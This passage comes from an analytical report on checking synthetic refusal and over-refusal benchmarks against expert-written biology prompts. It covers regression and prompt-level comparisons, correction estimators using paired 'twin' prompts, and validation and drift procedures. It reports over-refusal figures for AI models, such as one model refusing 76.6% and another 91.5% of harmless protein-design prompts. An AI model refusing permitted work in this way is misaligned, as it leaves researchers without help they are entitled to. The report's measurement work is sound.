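Desai and colleagues tried to separate the effect of subject from the effect of answer format. They compared pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, using a regression to test whether sharing a subject or a format predicted how strongly a pair correlated. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. When they defined format only by whether a judge model scored the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the subject coefficient fell to −0.058.

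The second result is less striking than it looks because the regression couldn't clearly separate the effect of sharing a judge format from the effect of both benchmarks measuring refusals. In this group, every refusal benchmark except the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench used a judge model, and no other benchmark did.

SG-Bench gives clearer evidence that format matters. Its multiple-choice version ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal benchmarks with written answers. Bias benchmarks show a similar effect. The average correlation between racial bias and gender bias scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than that between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. A synthetic set should therefore keep the format of the expert set it replaces, since a multiple-choice substitute for open-ended questions would probably measure something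 else.

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks prompt by prompt. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gives every AI model a single underlying trait and another that gives it a separate trait for each benchmark. They then used AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, to measure how much better the separate traits predicted held-out results.

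| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| Two capability benchmarks | 0.012 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

The small gain for over-refusal benchmarks is encouraging for synthetic sets, because a single trait predicts a model's answers on OR-Bench, XSTest and SGXSTest almost as well as separate traits do. But this result covers only three benchmarks, and the trait could again be general caution.

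The large gain in the last row may be partly an artefact. A higher value of the shared trait raises a model's chance of a good score on every prompt. But a more cautious model does better on harmful prompts and worse on harmless ones, so the shared trait can't represent caution, even if caution is the only difference between models. Desai and colleagues explain this limitation in a footnote. They reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't report doing the same for over-refusal. The 0.062 gain is therefore weak evidence that refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones are separate abilities.

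### The same models in different biology benchmarks

None of these comparisons tests a synthetic set against one written by domain experts. Language researchers wrote XSTest, and no biologist wrote any of the other over-refusal sets. The evidence from biology is less direct, because several teams have tested some of the same models but their prompts, scorers, access routes and dates differed.

The table compares some of these results. RefusalBench made its prompts by filling in templates, experts wrote BioTIER's prompts, and a language model wrote most of BioCalibrate's.

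| Model | Kind of prompt | Refused in the other benchmark | Refused in BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Harmless | 76.6% (RefusalBench) | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Dangerous or dual-use | 100% (RefusalBench) | 95%, and 95% in July |
| Grok 4.20 | Dangerous or dual-use | 81.7% (RefusalBench) | 80.2%, then 68.0% in July |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dangerous or dual-use | 17.0% (RefusalBench) | 45.5%, then 73.5% in July |
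| Claude Sonnet 4 | Dangerous or dual-use | 13% (BioCalibrate, top risk level) | 28.1% |

The ranking of models can change with the test date alone. RefusalBench and the first run of BioTIER both ranked Opus 4.8 above Grok 4.20 and Grok above Gemini 3.1 Pro. By July, Gemini had overtaken Grok on the same BioTIER prompts.

The test date is a less likely explanation for the gap on harmless prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of them in RefusalBench but only 21.3% in BioTIER, while refusal rates on this kind of prompt changed by no more than about two percentage points for the four models that SecureBio re-tested. Differences in scoring are also unlikely to be the main reason, because the two teams' rules differ mainly on empty replies, which were rare in RefusalBench.

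The type of task is a better explanation. RefusalBench's harmless prompts are all protein-design tasks, whereas Marshall and colleagues included requests for explanations, troubleshooting, literature references and health advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6's BioTIER results also support this explanation. The model refused protein-engineering prompts far more often than ordinary biology prompts in general, although BioTIER has only a few prompts on protein engineering.

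Refusal rates could also depend on how a model is accessed, particularly for Anthropic's models, whose refusals in RefusalBench seem to have come mostly from a filter. The same model could have a very different rate if accessed through a route with a different filter or none.

For Claude Sonnet 4, either BioCalibrate's less reliable scorer or its possibly milder queries could account for a gap of 15 points.

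Kimi K2.6 is the hardest case to explain. It refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts in RefusalBench, while no open-weight model refused more than 47.1% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. Kimi's weights are also open, so its developer is unlikely to have caused the gap by quietly changing the model, although a company hosting it could add or remove a filter. The gap is about three times as large as the difference between two teams' BioTIER results for GPT-oss 120B.

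Kimi also refused RefusalBench's harmless and dual-use prompts at almost the same rate, so its refusals probably depended more on the kind of task, or on how the researchers accessed the model, than on the protein involved. Running the harmless prompts from both benchmarks under the same conditions would show whether the task or the access method was responsible.

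## Using a small expert set to correct a large synthetic one

An evaluator who has a hundred expert prompts and several thousand synthetic ones can use the expert prompts to estimate the synthetic set's error for a particular model, then subtract that error from the synthetic result. Survey statisticians have long used this method, which they call the "difference estimator". *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to predictions from machine-learning systems.

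### How the correction works

Suppose a researcher wants the average of something that is hard to measure but that a model can predict with little effort. The researcher measures a small random sample and has the model predict every item, including those in the sample. The estimate is the average prediction over the large set minus the average prediction error (prediction minus measurement) in the small sample. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided that both sets come from the same population and the researcher used neither to build the model.

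Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) applied the method to model evaluation in *AutoEval Done Right*. They estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers from a few labelled photos and many unlabelled ones, using each classifier's own confidence as the automatic label. The combined estimate was about as precise as one based on 50% more labelled photos and no unlabelled ones.

In that experiment, each photo had both a trusted label and a less reliable one. A synthetic refusal set and an expert set contain different prompts, so there are no matched results to subtract unless a synthetic prompt is generated to match each expert prompt. Similarly, in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a language model write each synthetic text from one real text, which makes the two correlated. They also warn that simply pooling real and synthetic data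 gives no statistical guarantee unless the generator reproduces reality perfectly. Neither paper tests refusals, so using matched prompts to measure them would adapt the method to a new task.

With *N* synthetic prompts in the main pool and *n* expert prompts with twins, the estimate is

refusal rate ≈ Σ*S* / *N* + Σ(*E* − *T*) / *n*

Here *S* is 1 if the model refuses a pool prompt and 0 if it answers, and *E* and *T* are defined the same way for an expert prompt and its twin. If a model refuses 50% of the pool, 48% of the twins and 40% of the expert prompts, the estimate is 50 + (40 − 48) = 42%.

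### Twins and pool must come from the same process

The correction removes the bias only if the twins resemble the pool. Suppose a generator writes the twins by rewording expert prompts but writes the pool from topic names alone. The model might refuse 40% of the expert prompts and 40% of the twins, but 60% of the cruder prompts in the pool. The correction would then be zero, and the estimate would be 60%, which is 20 points too high however many prompts were added.

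Filling the pool with more rewordings of the same hundred expert prompts doesn't work either. It would make the twins and the pool alike, but the evaluator would still have only a hundred different situations, and testing 5,000 versions of them wouldn't show how the model handles others.

One design that meets the condition starts from short briefs, each specifying a topic, a kind of request and a level of detail. The evaluator draws 5,100 briefs from a taxonomy and picks 100 at random. Experts write a prompt for each of the 100, and the generator writes one for each of the 5,100 without seeing the experts' prompts. The generator's prompts for the 100 shared briefs are the twins, and its other 5,000 prompts are the pool.

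With an existing expert set such as BioTIER, researchers would have to reconstruct the briefs from finished prompts and assume that the other 5,000 briefs came from the same population. Comparing the refusal rates on the twins and the pool would partly test that assumption. With 100 twins, a gap of more than about ten percentage points would be a warning sign.

Even a perfect design only estimates what a larger expert set of the same kind would show. If the taxonomy omits a hazard or the experts mislabel one, the estimate has the same fault.

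### How closely the twins have to match

Suppose a model refuses 40% of both kinds of prompt, with *n* = 100 and *N* = 5,000. The variance of a single yes-or-no result is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the expert prompts alone give a standard error of √(0.24/100), or 4.9 percentage points. With the correction, it is

√[0.24/*N* + 2 × 0.24 × (1 − ρ)/*n*]

where ρ is the correlation, across the 100 pairs, between refusing the expert prompt and refusing its twin. The table also gives the share of pairs in which the model refuses one prompt and answers the other. The last column is for a weighted version of the estimate.

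| Correlation within pairs | Pairs with different outcomes | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 24% | 4.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.4 | 29% | 5.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0 | 48% | 7.0 points | 4.9 points |

If the correlation is below about 0.51, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the synthetic prompts. Generating more synthetic prompts hardly helps, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs. At a correlation of 0.8, increasing the pool from 5,000 to 80,000 prompts lowers the standard error only from 3.2 to 3.1 points.

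The correction depends on how closely one model's refusals match across paired prompts, not on whether the two sets rank models similarly. Two sets could rank fifty models identically even if each model's refusals fell on unrelated prompts. The correlation within pairs would then be zero, and the plain correction would raise the standard error to 7.0 points. A proxy with badly wrong refusal rates can still be useful if the model tends to refuse the twins of the expert prompts it refuses.

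The weighted version multiplies the synthetic results by a number λ:

Σ*E* / *n* + λ(Σ*S* / *N* − Σ*T* / *n*)

The weighted estimate equals the plain correction when the weight λ is 1 and ignores the synthetic prompts when λ is 0. When the refusal rates are equal and the pool is large, the best weight is close to the correlation. In theory, the weighted estimate is never less precise than an estimate from the expert prompts alone, but only if the evaluator knows the best weight.

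Estimating the weight from a small sample adds error, which Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed data and a very large pool, the weighted estimate is more accurate than one from the trusted data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is about 0.10 with 100 pairs and 0.32 with twelve, the number of prompts in BioTIER's blind-spot theme. Refusals are yes-or-no results, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

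Mani and colleagues also show that using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. The usual remedy is to split the pairs in half, choose the weight on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the thresholds to about 0.14 for 100 pairs and 0.50 for 12.

To compare two models, the evaluator needs a different correlation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, study comparisons between translation systems. They take the difference between two systems' human ratings on each sentence and correlate it with the difference between their automatic scores. When the pool is large, the square of this correlation is roughly the share of human ratings that the automatic scores can save, which is 64% for a correlation of 0.8 and 16% for 0.4.

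So for refusals, the twins have to show the same differences between two models as the expert prompts do. Two similarly strict models differ on relatively few prompts, and those are probably borderline ones, where a small change of wording could change whether a model refuses. The correlation between the differences could therefore be much lower than 0.8 even if the correlation for each model is 0.8.

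### What correlation to expect

No published study seems to report a correlation between expert-written biology prompts and synthetic twins, but studies of how consistently models refuse suggest that a correlation of 0.8 would be hard to reach. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from existing datasets, including OR-Bench and PHTest, and generated five rewordings of each. The models often accepted one wording and refused a close paraphrase. But the paper's scores measure how refused prompts differ from the nearest accepted ones, not the correlation an evaluator would need. The similarity filter was also fairly loose, so some rewordings may have changed the request.

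Models sometimes respond differently to the same prompt, even with identical wording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models, varying the temperature and the random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the response changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Some of the changes came from the judge model rather than the model under test.

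This inconsistency limits how closely any twin's results can match the original's. Suppose a model always refuses 30% of prompts, always answers 50%, and refuses the remaining 20% half the time. With one run per prompt, even a word-for-word copy of each prompt would correlate with the original at only 0.79. If the evaluator averages ten runs of each prompt, that correlation rises to 0.97. A pilot with repeated runs is therefore worth doing before anyone generates thousands of prompts.

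### When there are no expert results for a new model

An evaluator who can't run the expert set may still have other people's results on it for earlier models. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) presents a method for this case. For each earlier model, the evaluator subtracts the refusal rate on the synthetic set from the rate on the expert set. The evaluator uses the spread of these gaps to build an interval for the new model's refusal rate on the expert set.

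With 19 earlier models, adding the smallest gap to the new model's synthetic rate gives the lower end of a 90% interval, and adding the largest gap gives the upper end. If the gaps range from −12 to +3 points and the new model refuses 60% of the synthetic prompts, the interval is 48% to 63%. At least 19 earlier models are needed for a usable 90% interval, and at least 39 for a 95% interval.

Tan and Zrnic tested the approach on 73 chat models, using votes from people and from an automatic rater on which of the same two answers was better. When they treated the automatic votes as human ones, their 90% intervals contained the human result for only 19% of the models. When they based the intervals on the gaps between human and automatic results for the other models, the intervals contained the human result for 92%.

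The method assumes that the new model is like a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. That would be a poor assumption if the new model's developer had just introduced a biology filter. Nineteen models from four developers would also provide less information than nineteen unrelated models.

### A validation procedure

An evaluator who wants to use a synthetic set without running expert prompts every time should validate it first. A reasonable procedure has six steps.

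1. State the job: estimating refusal rates, ranking models or finding the topics a model gets wrong. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), which proposes a framework for simulated survey answers, ties validity to the intended use and warns against accepting synthetic answers because they look plausible.

2. Fix the pass mark before running either set. For refusal rates, it could be a maximum error for any single model. The expert set has to be large enough to test it. At a 40% refusal rate, the evaluator would need more than 1,000 expert prompts to show with 95% confidence that even a perfect proxy was within three points. A mark chosen after seeing the results proves little, since almost any proxy passes some test.

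3. Have specialists label a random sample of the synthetic prompts without seeing the existing labels. They should also list any topics they expected to find but didn't.

4. Run both sets on the same days under one scorer, with the same access route and settings. Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

5. Test the proxy on models that played no part in building it. This excludes the generator, the models that judged the labels, and any model whose refusals decided which prompts to keep. It is safer to exclude their whole families too, for the same reason that Desai and colleagues resample families instead of single models.

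6. Report the results by topic. This takes more expert prompts than an overall rate does. Twelve expert prompts on a topic give a margin of error of roughly 28 points either way at a 40% refusal rate. Twins with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce that to about 18, which is still too wide for most decisions. The evaluator should therefore commission more expert prompts for the topics that matter most.

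### When a validation expires

A successful validation applies only to the models tested, at the time of testing, and developers often change their systems without saying so. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes providers changing a model's weights and safety policies while customers' software keeps calling the same address. These changes can make the model refuse requests it used to answer. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one that customers receive. BioTIER's July re-run showed how quickly such changes can affect biology refusals.

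Refusal rates can rise or fall from one model version to the next. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer standard refusals than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often.

If a change affects expert and synthetic prompts equally, the evaluator can reuse the old correction and rerun only the synthetic set. Otherwise, the old correction is no longer valid. Suppose that in May a model refuses 50% of the synthetic prompts and 40% of the expert ones, so the correction is −10 points. The developer then adds a filter that blocks detailed technical requests, which are more common in the expert set. The synthetic rate rises to 55% and the expert rate to 65%. An evaluator who reused the May correction would report 45%, which is 20 points too low.

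*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh one. It also proposes measuring the share of requests for which the outcome differs between two versions. If 10% of all requests change from answered to refused and another 10% change from refused to answered, the refusal rate stays the same but this measure is 20%. Running the same version twice shows how much of that is ordinary variation.

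*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, first measuring how much apparent drift is noise. It reports a real change that a single overall score would have missed because the change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour. For a refusal proxy, the most useful comparison is between the expert prompts and their twins. If many more outcomes change in one group than in the other, the old correction no longer applies.

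A proxy can also become unreliable because developers train on it. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) already uses 1,200 prompts from OR-Bench's full set as seeds for training data meant to reduce over-refusal. The paper sensibly measures over-refusal on five other benchmarks, but one of them, FalseReject, was built using OR-Bench. A model trained this way could improve on OR-Bench and benchmarks derived from it without becoming any better at answering biologists' questions.

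A similar problem appears to affect safety filters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one filter's accuracy was 91.0% on public prompts but 33.8% on 145 newly written ones, although the new prompts were also less explicit and probably harder.

To check for training on the proxy, an evaluator can generate a fresh batch of prompts with the same generator and instructions. If a model does clearly better on the published prompts than on the fresh ones, it has probably learned from the published prompts. An evaluator who uses the twin method should publish both the pool and the twins or neither, because if only the pool is public, training can change the model's behaviour on the pool so that it no longer matches its behaviour on the twins.

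A team can also invalidate its own proxy by adjusting it until it agrees with the expert results. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of a generator on ten models, and every version has a true correlation of 0.70 with the expert set. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically show a correlation of about 0.92. In practice the versions would share some error, because all of them are compared with the same expert results, so the inflation would be smaller. Gill and colleagues' small development check on their DROP questions gave too optimistic a result for a similar reason.

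Tan and Zrnic advise choosing any adjustable setting on data not used to compute the final interval. For a refusal proxy, this means splitting both the expert prompts and the test models into a development part and a part held out until the end. The team can use the held-out part only once. If the proxy fails and they revise it in response, those prompts become development data, and the experts must write new ones for the next validation.
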